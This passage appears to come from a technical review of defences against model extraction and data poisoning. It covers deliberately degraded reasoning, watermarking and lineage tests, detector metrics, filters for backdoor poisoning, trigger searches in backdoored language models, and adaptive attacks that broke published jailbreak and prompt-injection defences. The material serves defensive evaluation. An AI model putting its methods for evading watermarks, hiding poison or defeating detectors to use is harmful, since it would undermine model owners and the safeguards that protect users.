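Accuracy also understates the damage. In tests of this kind, researchers often use "answer forcing", which means they add a heading for the final answer after the model's reasoning and let the model fill in the rest. A model can score well this way even if its reasoning is unreadable. In one example from Savani's team, from a setting with about 71% accuracy, the teacher begins a simple problem about selling paintings by repeating the word "fiber" and apologising that it can't help with sales calculations. It then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters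 for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should measure fluency and usability as well as accuracy.

### DOGe and Trace Rewriting

Antidistillation sampling also slows the service, since two copies of the proxy have to run alongside the teacher. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by retraining the teacher's last layer in advance. The training rewards correct answers and reasoning that is hard for proxy students to predict. The second reward applies only to the reasoning, to protect the final answer. A provider can keep both an ordinary and a defensive last layer and switch between them.

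The defended 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.5 points on school mathematics and lost 2.4 on a test of science questions. Students trained on its answers scored 9 to 39 points below the baseline, depending on the student and the test. However, Li and colleagues describe the baseline both as a student of the undefended teacher and as the original model before any distillation. If it was a student of the undefended teacher, the defence may only have cancelled the benefit of distillation. If it was the original model, training on the defended teacher's answers made the student worse than it was before.

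The strength setting also has a narrow safe range. Raising it to about three times its default brought both the teacher's and the student's scores close to zero. Even at the default, the teacher's reasoning typically contained more doubts and redundant checks, and in a rare failure it mixed languages and included meaningless words before reaching the right answer.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes using a second language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. To find the rewriting instruction that most harmed student models, the researchers had another model propose instructions, trained proxy students on the rewritten text, and used the results to guide the next proposals. The best instruction cut student accuracy by as much as 61.3%, and more capable students lost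 more accuracy.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on school mathematics and 22% on harder problems, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriter was much larger, with 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion. A company protecting its best model probably wouldn't see the same gain, because it has no stronger model to do the rewriting. A weaker rewriter could add errors, and any rewriter adds cost and delay.

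All these results come from small teacher models, tested mostly on mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues tested the three methods under one protocol and found weaker and less consistent effects. Re-tests such as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have cast further doubt on the protection.

### Altering answers for suspected extractors

These methods can make a service worse, so it makes sense to use them only on suspected extractors, as the September advisory recommends. But honest customers whom the detector flags by mistake may then get worse service.

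How much such a customer loses depends on what they use the model for. Someone who wants only a final figure may lose little under DOGe or Trace Rewriting, which are meant to leave the final answer unchanged. But a pupil learning algebra from the worked steps is in much the same position as the student model, and an engineer who checks the reasoning before approving a repair could be misled. Under antidistillation sampling, the final answer may be wrong as well. Libon and colleagues point out that honest users would then have to repeat their questions until they got a correct answer. That works only if they can recognise a wrong one, which is easier for a programmer with a test suite than for someone asking about a medicine.

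Blocking a request is less harmful than silently altering the answer in one respect, because the customer can see the block and complain. Silent alteration produces few complaints, so the provider also loses its best source of information about false alarms. In the provider's records, the detector could appear to make almost no mistakes just because nobody noticed them.

One can reasonably argue that altering answers isn't dishonest towards a real distiller, because a company that lied about its identity to get an account has a weak claim to honest answers. But the provider is acting on suspicion, and some of the customers it suspects have told the truth. Other customers who learn that a provider sometimes writes misleading reasoning on purpose also can't be sure that their own answers are unaltered.

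Providers already use some deception of this kind. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which showed that Anthropic's API silently adds invented tool definitions to the hidden instructions in some sessions.

Withholding reasoning is easier to defend than falsifying it. A provider that alters answers can state in its terms of service that it may degrade the output of accounts it suspects of extraction, without revealing how. It should set an end date for each alteration, and block answers rather than alter them wherever a wrong answer could injure someone.

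Attackers have a good chance of noticing altered answers. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the accused companies already look for countermeasures, and a company with thousands of accounts can compare the answers those accounts receive. The garbled output from strong antidistillation sampling would be obvious. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game between the provider and an attacker who is looking for alterations, and its method changes only the few parts of the reasoning that matter most to a student model. This makes the text more coherent, but keeping the changes hidden limits how much damage the provider can do.

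The same paper describes anti-distillation as a form of data poisoning, in which the provider poisons the student's training data. As with other poisoned data, the altered answers may spread. If an honest customer publishes them on the web, other developers and the provider itself may train on them.

### A watermark and how to test for it

A provider that fails to prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. The best-known provenance signal is a watermark based on "green" and "red" tokens, which *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses as its starting point. Before the model chooses each token, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary, effectively at random, into a green list and a red list. In the paper's tests, each list is half the vocabulary. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green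 tokens. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

Unmarked text should be about half green. The z-score measures how far a text is from that, in standard deviations:

z = (green tokens − γn) ÷ √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of tokens and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. For 400 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance alone gives about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. The table applies the test to invented examples, in which the student has learned only a slight preference for green tokens.

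| Text tested | Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's marked answer | 400 | 250 | 200 | 5 |
| Student's text, short sample | 400 | 208 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Student's text, long sample | 40,000 | 20,800 | 20,000 | 8 |

A z-score of 5 or more would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. The student's text is 52% green in both samples, which could easily happen by chance in 400 tokens but almost never would in 40,000. The tester has to count each repeated phrase only once, because the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so repeats add no new evidence.

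### Radioactivity and antidistillation fingerprinting

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that student models inherit such watermarks. The inherited mark can be strong even if most of the training data is unmarked. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports cases where only 5% of the fine-tuning data was marked, yet the detection result would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The 2024 paper also found that, without a watermark, a teacher's text is difficult to detect in a student's training data under realistic conditions. A provider therefore has to start marking its model's answers before the extraction happens.

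An ordinary watermark raises all green tokens equally, including unlikely ones that a student may never learn to use. Xu and colleagues adapted the method behind antidistillation sampling to choose tokens that a student will learn from. They again use a proxy student, and the change to each token's score is proportional to:

q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one

Here q is the proxy's probability for the token, and L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens. A green token to which the proxy assigns a probability of 50% therefore gets 50 times the boost of one to which it assigns 1%.

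This lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong from a student that never trained on marked text. A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for a public accusation, because about one in 100 unrelated models would be expected to produce a result this strong by chance. Testing more text or marking more strongly would help, but strong marking lowers the teacher's accuracy, which was only 52% at one strong setting.

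For that reason, Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only suspicious traffic. The mark weakens as the unmarked share of the student's data grows, so a detector that misses most of an attacker's accounts also weakens any later proof of copying. A student whose parameters are public is easier to test, because the tester can compute its exact probabilities instead of collecting sample answers.

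Ma and colleagues tried a different kind of mark, which works much like a harmless backdoor. They inserted a secret trigger and its paired response into 10% of the teacher's reasoning, then checked whether the trigger produced the response in the student. With 20 test questions, they detected the mark in at least 99% of trials for all three students, with a false alarm rate of 2% for one student and zero for the others. An older method based on synonyms also detected nearly every student, but it wrongly flagged nearly every model that hadn't been trained on the teacher's output.

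Even those low false alarm rates were measured on very few innocent models. The researchers ran 100 trials for each, but the trials used different questions, not different models. A company accused on this evidence could fairly ask how often the test flags models from other developers. Liu and colleagues also tested other marking methods and found that the signal did not consistently survive the student's training.

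### Lineage tests

A provider that never marked its answers can still use a lineage test, such as DuFFin, which Yan and colleagues published in 2026. Suppose the tester asks 200 diagnostic questions, and 20 unrelated models agree with the teacher on between 61 and 84 of them. A suspect that agrees on 131 clearly stands out, but 20 comparison models support only a modest statistical claim, because an unrelated suspect would still have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first. More comparison models would strengthen the claim.

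The choice of comparison models matters as much as their number. Two models may agree because they learned from the same public data, or because both developers started from the same open model. If the comparison models share neither with the teacher, a suspect that does may wrongly appear to have copied it. The questions also have to cover whatever the student copied. Liu and colleagues found DuFFin unreliable because it did not consistently rank real students above unrelated models.

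### What the evidence shows in a dispute

Each kind of evidence supports a different part of an accusation.

| Evidence | What it can support | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | A company collected answers | It used them for evaluation or ordinary work |
| Watermark in a text | The marked model wrote the text | A student that inherited the mark wrote it |
| Provenance signal in a student | Marked text was in the student's training data | The developer got the text from the web or from another company |
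| Lineage test | The student behaves unusually like the teacher | Both models share training data or a common ancestor |

None of these methods proves that the developer lacked permission, which depends on contracts, or that the copied material made the student much better. A student that has inherited a watermark may also produce marked text, so a third company's model trained on that text could inherit the watermark even if the company never used the original teacher.

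A provider can build a stronger case by combining account records with a watermark. It could mark the answers it sends to each suspected network of accounts with a separate key and leave everyone else's answers unmarked. If a rival's model later shows the mark for one key, answers sent to that network probably reached the model's training data, directly or through a reseller. Treasury Secretary Bessent offered no evidence of this kind for his claim about watermarks in Chinese models.

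### False claims of ownership

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2024, showed that a dishonest accuser can exploit common tests designed to catch developers who steal models. The accuser can prepare unusual inputs that make many independently trained models respond in the same way, then present them as the fingerprint of its own model. A model that was not stolen will match the fingerprint, and the accuser will seem to have followed the rules. Preventing this is as hard as making models resistant to such inputs in general, which researchers have struggled with for years.

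*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same problem in three later fingerprinting methods. After the manipulation, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as genuine copies did, or closer. Registering fingerprints with a trusted party does not solve this, because a dishonest accuser can register a misleading fingerprint early and use it against models that appear later. The paper proposes a targeted fingerprint meant to resist false claims.

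Watermark tests are open to a simpler kind of cheating. The calculation assumes that the accuser chose the key independently of the suspect model. An accuser who tries a million keys on an innocent model can expect one to give a one-in-a-million result, and can then report only that one. An honest accuser can make a similar mistake by testing hundreds of models and publishing only the strongest match.

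A company that wants others to believe its test should therefore have a neutral party generate the key at random, and deposit a hash of the key and the test questions before the suspect model comes out. The neutral party should later run the same test on many models with no connection to the teacher, including some released after the deposit. If those models also match, the suspect's match is not evidence of copying. The company should disclose how many models and keys it tried, since a court or regulator can't interpret the result without those numbers.

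## Measuring whether a detector works

A company's claim that its detector "catches 95% of attacks" is incomplete without the unit it counted, which could be queries, accounts, campaigns, training documents or finished models. The same detector can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose an extraction campaign uses 1,000 accounts and the provider flags 200 of them. The detection rate is 20% if the provider counts accounts, but 100% if it counts campaigns, because it detected the only one. The campaign rate is enough for someone who wants to know whether extraction is happening, but the account rate matters more to someone trying to stop it, because the other 800 accounts are still collecting answers.

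Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, cites a real case in which a test of query content found only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, but 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged did belong to the campaign. Khilar starts from such accounts and looks for others that the same software controls, by comparing when requests arrive and when answers finish. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several kinds of campaign software. But it can't show why the accounts belong together, and a company that spreads one queue of work over several of its own accounts produces the same timing. A detector could therefore be excellent at finding coordinated accounts and still raise many false alarms about extraction.

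The MMD detector from Liu, Guo and Dong works far better on large batches of queries than on small ones. But if a large batch mixes many customers' queries, an alarm indicates only that some of those queries are part of an extraction attempt, and the provider still has to find the account responsible.

A provider has plenty of honest accounts for testing a detector that flags accounts, but only a limited number of independent models for testing one that flags finished models. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) addresses this shortage with "shadow" models, which the tester trains to learn what scores to expect. The test caught every distilled model with no false alarms. However, it assumes that the suspect model's developer used the same training procedure as the tester and that the suspect's training data included the tester's questions, and an accuser can rarely establish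 either.

| Unit | What a false alarm does | What a good detection rate can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Blocks or alters one honest answer | Thousands of other queries from the same attacker |
| Account | Cuts off a customer | A few busy accounts that collect most of the data |
| Campaign | Cuts off a group of customers at once | Most of the campaign's accounts still working |
| Document | Discards one harmless document | Enough surviving poison to plant a backdoor |
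| Model | Leads to a false accusation, or the rejection of a sound model | Kinds of copying or backdoor missing from the test |

### How many alarms are right

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. It depends on the detection rate d, the false alarm rate f and the base rate b:

precision = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them are being used to extract its model, and its detector catches 90% of those. The table shows the results at three false alarm rates.

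| False alarm rate | Extractors flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

This provider has 999 honest accounts for every extractor. At a 1% false alarm rate, suspending every flagged account would cut off 11 honest customers for each extractor caught. Anthropic reports a rate of under 0.1%. If that rate is per account, about half of the alarms could still be wrong where extractors are as rare as in this example.

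Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that are attackers. If only 100 of the million accounts were extracting, precision at a 0.01% false alarm rate would fall from 90% to 47%. Many laboratory tests use equal numbers of attackers and honest customers, which makes precision look much better. With 1,000 of each, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 900 attackers and 10 honest customers, for a precision of 99%. On the provider's million accounts, with 1,000 attackers among them, the same detector has a precision of 8%. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate, then calculate precision using its own estimate of the base rate.

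A detector with low precision can still be useful as a first stage. In the example, it narrows a million accounts to 10,890, of which 8% are extracting. A second check with the same two rates would leave 810 extractors and about 100 honest accounts, for a precision of 89%. As with combined warning signs, this works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

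Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. The detector with a 1% false alarm rate correctly classifies 989,910 of the million accounts, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A program that never raises an alarm correctly classifies all 999,000 honest accounts, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.9%, even though it catches no extractors and the detector catches 90% of them.

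Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, shows the same problem in a detector that sorts user sessions into ordinary use and several types of attack. About 98% of the sessions were ordinary. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the categories, so a rare type of attack counts as much as ordinary use. The detector's macro-F1 was 0.295 when it chose the most likely category for each session, and 0.489 when it used thresholds instead. The thresholds raised macro-F1 without lowering accuracy, but someone measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the improvement. Lee simulated the sessions because there is no public, labelled dataset of abusive use, so these scores may not carry over to a real service.

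### ROC curves and low false alarm rates

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. Random scores produce a diagonal line, while a perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

AUC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it gives equal weight to parts of the curve that no operator would use. Consider two invented detectors:

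- Detector A gives half of the attackers higher scores than any honest customer, but can't tell the other half from honest customers.
- Detector B gives half of the honest customers lower scores than any attacker, but can't tell the other half from attackers.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Detector A catches 50% of attackers and Detector B catches 0.2%. Detector B might help clear honest customers of suspicion, but it would be nearly useless for deciding whom to suspend.

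A better figure is the detection rate at a fixed, low false alarm rate. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a filter that flags text a language model finds unpredictable. With a false alarm rate of up to 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poisoned text in one dataset and none in two others. The AUCs were 0.41, 0.10 and 0.08, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging predictable text instead might help. That would turn an AUC of 0.08 into 0.92, but a tester who chooses the direction after seeing the results has to confirm them on new data. The next attacker's text may also be less predictable than normal text.

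Suppliers also need many innocent cases to support a claim of a very low false alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarms on n innocent cases, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. A supplier who claims 0.01% therefore needs to test the detector on about 30,000 honest accounts without a false alarm.

### How soon the alarm comes

A detection rate doesn't show how much the attacker collected before being detected. Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying that it bans distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after they start. That is fast, but an average detection time includes only the accounts that a provider detects.

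Suppose an extraction campaign runs 1,000 accounts for 30 days, and each sends 50 queries an hour. The provider bans 90% of the accounts after two hours and never detects the rest. The 900 banned accounts collect 90,000 answers, and the 100 missed accounts collect 3.6 million. The provider can truthfully report that it detects extraction within two hours, even though nearly 98% of the answers went to accounts it never detected. It can estimate this loss by running its own test campaigns and counting every answer they collect.

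Even 90,000 answers may be useful to an attacker. In experiments that Khilar cites, a very small student model, with 360 million parameters, gained 10.4 percentage points on school mathematics from 3,000 answers to problems in a public dataset. The hardest kind of campaign to detect used real users' prompts, chosen to favour mathematics, but the student gained only 2.2 points from it. Evaluators should therefore measure how much each missed campaign improved a student model, because a detector that misses only campaigns of little value is better than its detection rate suggests.

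Detectors that need a lot of data can also be too slow. Accounts in Alibaba's alleged first campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, so a detector that waited for 1,500 queries from one account would usually have been too late. Even MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic caught while it was still running, came to over 13 million exchanges. A provider that reports early detection should also report how many answers it had sent by then.

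A developer who detects poisoning before training can delete the poisoned documents, but one who detects it later has to retrain the model, and after release someone may already have used the backdoor.

### Judging a poisoning filter by the model it produces

A filter can remove most of the poison and still fail to stop the attack. *TraceGuard*, the filter for image and text data, removed 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones on average across 19 attacks. In 13 of these, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in a model trained on the filtered data. But in one of the other six, the filter removed 91% of the poison and the success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test on that attack, the success rate was 79% when only the poison the filter had detected was removed and 1.55% when all of it was removed, so the few examples the filter missed were enough to keep the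 attack working.

Speech recognition has the same problem. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), filtering removed 99% of the poisoned recordings but left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate jump. The model's accuracy on ordinary commands stayed at about 94.7%, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

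Standard tests of language models are no more sensitive. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports poisoning 1% of the training examples for 12 open models. In each model's most vulnerable setting, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of the 12, while scores on standard tests fell by at most one point. Wu and colleagues built poisoned datasets that raised models' scores on unaltered benchmarks by 2 to 37 points, and the backdoors in those models worked at least 92% of the time. Clean data might have raised the scores as much, but a developer who chose data by its effect on benchmarks would have had a reason to choose the poisoned set.

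A proper evaluation therefore trains a model on the filtered data and measures how often the attack still works. It also needs two comparison models, and the TraceGuard evaluation included both. The first is trained on data with every poisoned example removed, which shows the best that any filter could do. The second is trained on data with as many examples removed as the filter took out, but chosen at random, which shows whether the filter does better than simply discarding that much data. In one attack, filtering with TraceGuard left a success rate of about 4%, compared with more than 87% after random removal.

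*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of evaluation to a subtle attack that makes a model favour a particular person, country or religion. Two filters that had caught every example of a known backdoor caught less than 6% of the new poison. They flagged about the same share of clean data, so they did no better than chance. In the test most favourable to the defender, the researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and had it filter the data. GPT-4.1, trained on what was left, still named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers, compared with 80% when data was removed at random instead.

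Draganov and colleagues also questioned the finished models directly and used a judge model to decide whether something was wrong. The judge flagged every model with the simple version of the attack, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time.

Evaluators should report both the number and the share of poisoned examples that survive a filter. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number determined whether a backdoor worked. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect of their attack depended on the share instead; 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000.

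False alarms do much less harm here than they do with accounts, because discarding a harmless document hurts nobody much, but they can still remove a lot of data. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of clean single-source collections and 20% of a clean collection from mixed sources. For one attack, it also missed the poison at all four of the tested poisoning rates below 5%. A real attacker may control far less than 5% of the data, so a filter's average at higher rates may be a poor guide to how well it works in real use.

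### A benchmark for finding triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding a backdoor in a finished language model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained matching clean models for comparison. The tester has a model's parameters and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor.

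The researchers got the best results by adding about 24,000 different tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranking them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A real tester might not have it there, especially if it is a phrase or a style of writing.

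A high-scoring token doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor either. In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was no evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues treat a model this easy to manipulate as suspicious in itself.

Some of the planted backdoors barely worked. Of those meant to make a 7-billion-parameter model's answers negative, the strongest succeeded only 5% of the time. Missing such a weak backdoor matters little, so benchmark designers should confirm that each attack works before counting a miss as a failure.

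### Six extraction attacks and ten defences

The benchmark Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 is the broadest comparison of defences against extraction. It covers six attacks, ten defences and two ways of rewriting a teacher's answers before training a student on them. The tests of attacks and rewriting used Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as the teacher and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) as the student. The tests of defences used Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. The standard budget was 1,000 queries.

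They measured each student in three ways. Capability is the student's average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Fidelity is how closely the student's answers to 3,000 other prompts match the teacher's in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text scores about 0. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

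| Attack | How the student learns | Capability | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Copies the teacher's answers to a fixed set of queries | 61.1% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Model Leeching | Copies only the final answer from each response | 61.1% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| SODA | Learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| QEDKS | Copies answers to queries that grow out of earlier answers | 59.1% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
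| LoRD | Repeatedly compares its own answers with the teacher's | 57.4% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a second model that tells student from teacher | 55.8% | 0.15 | 0.56 |

The student model in Model Leeching did as well on the tests as any other student, but its outputs were not much like the teacher's. A defence judged only by fidelity, or how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, could therefore appear to have stopped an attack that had copied the useful abilities.

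More queries did not reliably help. SeqKD's student scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000, and its answers became much more repetitive at the largest budget. The student was already a capable model, and Liu and colleagues don't report its score before extraction. It may have learned very little from the teacher, which would mean there was little extraction for a defence to prevent.

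**Anti-distillation.** The researchers tested the defences on only three of the six attacks. The table shows the change in the student's capability, in percentage points, when a defence protected the teacher's answers.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had a sizeable effect. The developers of these defences had reported much larger losses, mostly on mathematics problems. Changes of a point or less may be noise. The tables have no error margins, and they give two scores, 61.1% and 58.3%, for a SeqKD student trained on unprotected answers from the same Llama teacher at the same budget.

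**Query detection.** MMD and SEAT each flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, while PRADA flagged none. Of the SeqKD batches, MMD flagged none, and SEAT and PRADA each flagged 5%. The low SeqKD rates are unsurprising, since four-fifths of SeqKD's query pool came from real conversations with chatbots. The batches were also small, at 50 queries each.

The false alarm rates are close to meaningless because the researchers tested each detector on only four honest batches. PRADA's 25% rate comes from a single wrongly flagged batch. MMD and SEAT had no false alarms, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still flag none of the four one time in 16.

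**Provenance signals.** Antidistillation fingerprinting left no detectable mark in any student. GINSEW, which hides a regular pattern in the teacher's word choices, raised the detection score most clearly in the QEDKS student. But a SODA student trained only on unmarked text scored even higher, so no single threshold could have separated marked students from clean ones.

The most worrying result is for Radioactivity, the test for an inherited watermark. It gave nearly the same p-value for the QEDKS student trained on marked answers (about 1 in 39 million) as for the one trained on unmarked answers (about 1 in 38 million), so it was reacting to something other than the watermark. A provider that tested only the marked student would have missed this, because that p-value on its own looks like overwhelming proof of copying.

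**Lineage.** DuFFin mostly scored the extracted students below the comparison models, the reverse of what a provider would want. An independent Qwen model with 7 billion parameters agreed with the teacher on 71% of the diagnostic questions, while the SeqKD and SODA students agreed on only 25%. The student scored higher in two of the 12 possible pairs of one extracted student and one comparison model, which gives an AUC of 0.17. Three of the four comparison models belonged to the same Qwen family as the teacher, so the test may have picked up the family resemblance.

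### When a missing signal counts as evasion

Liu and colleagues then trained SeqKD students on marked answers that software had paraphrased or translated into French and back. A low detector score could mean that the rewriting had removed the mark, or that the student would not have picked it up even without rewriting. The researchers therefore count evasion only if training on the unaltered marked answers raises the score above that of a clean student and rewriting the answers lowers it.

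Two of the three signals failed the first condition. Antidistillation fingerprinting scored zero throughout, and GINSEW's score was lower for the marked student than for the clean one. Only Radioactivity moved in the right direction, with a p-value of 0.90 for the clean student and 0.31 for the marked one. The marked student's p-value then rose to 0.53 after paraphrasing and 0.80 after translation. A p-value as low as 0.31 would occur by chance nearly a third of the time, so there was little signal even before these changes, which Liu and colleagues describe as partially weakening it.

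The cost of rewriting is clearer. Each cell shows the student's capability, then its fidelity.

| Answers used for training | Antidistillation fingerprinting | GINSEW | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 60.3%, 0.33 | 56.3%, 0.38 | 58.1%, 0.38 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.7%, 0.14 | 56.2%, 0.17 | 56.1%, 0.17 |
| Marked, then translated twice | 48.9%, 0.04 | 51.1%, 0.05 | 48.6%, 0.09 |

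Translation lowered the student's capability by 5 to 11 points. Paraphrasing lowered it by less than 4 points, and by almost nothing with GINSEW, though the student sounded much less like the teacher. An attacker who cares only about abilities might accept that.

The benchmark used only open models and at most 10,000 queries, whereas the campaigns Anthropic described involved millions. A mark too weak to detect after 1,000 answers might be obvious after a million. The results are good evidence that a defence that works against one attack can fail against another, but weak evidence of how any defence would perform at a large provider.

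### DistillGuard and the cost to users

Liu and colleagues measured what defences did to the student but not what they did to the teacher's customers. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured both. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion, and the student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts. Jiang scored each defence with two ratios:

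distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence ÷ student's score without it

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence ÷ teacher's score without it)

A provider wants both to be low. Jiang tested nine settings on mathematics, programming and conversation. The table shows four of these settings, with the cost averaged over the three tests.

| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Cost to users |
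|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 10% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31% |
| Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1% |

Of the 27 combinations of defence and test, only one cut the student's score by more than 7%. In that case, removing the reasoning more than halved the student's score in mathematics and cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%. The teacher's drop is odd because the defence was supposed to keep the final answer, which is all the test checks. The software may often have removed or garbled the answer along with the reasoning. If so, part of the student's loss came from bad training examples, and a cleaner version of the defence might protect less but also harm users' results less.

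The main results also leave out the student's score before distillation, so an effectiveness close to 1 could mean either that the defence failed or that the student had little to learn from the teacher. Jiang used a single pair of models from one family, and an attacker who asked each question once and trained on the answers without filtering them. Libon and colleagues point out that most tests of these defences assume an attacker this simple.

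A provider choosing a defence needs to test it against several different attacks, as Liu and colleagues did, and measure the burden on customers, as Jiang did. Neither benchmark does both. The provider should also test the student before any extraction, to see how much of the student's gain the defence blocks. If extraction raises the student's score from 50% to 60% without a defence and from 50% to 58% with one, the defence has blocked a fifth of the gain, although the student's final score is only about 3% lower.

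## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

A detection rate measured on recorded extraction campaigns is a best case, because the detector didn't exist when those attackers chose their tactics. Later attackers can open a few trial accounts, watch which ones the provider bans, and change tactics until the bans stop.

In an adaptive test, someone who knows how the defence works tries to beat it, with enough time and computing power for many approaches. Security engineers usually assume that attackers know a system's design and lack only its secret keys, because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error.

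### What happened to earlier defences

Researchers learned this lesson from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Many defences did well in their designers' tests, but other researchers then broke them with variations on simple, known attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke more defences in 2018, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke others in 2020.

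In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, MetaSecAlign, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks.

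Four of the 12 defences were detectors that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attackers got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, relies on a hidden check. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

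The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the contestants together beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A supplier whose defence has survived only automated attacks therefore still needs to test it against human attackers.

These percentages don't apply directly to extraction or poisoning. The automated search could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a distiller normally can't. A distiller must also collect thousands of answers without being stopped, while a jailbreaker needs only one success. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

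### Stating what the attacker can do

A supplier who claims that a defence "resists distillation" should state what kind of distiller it resists. Libon and colleagues propose describing the attacker in three ways:

- **Query budget:** the total number of requests the attacker can send to the teacher.
- **Data budget:** the number of different questions the attacker has available.
- **Interface profile:** what customers can send, what the provider does to an answer before returning it, and what customers get back, such as text alone or text with token probabilities.

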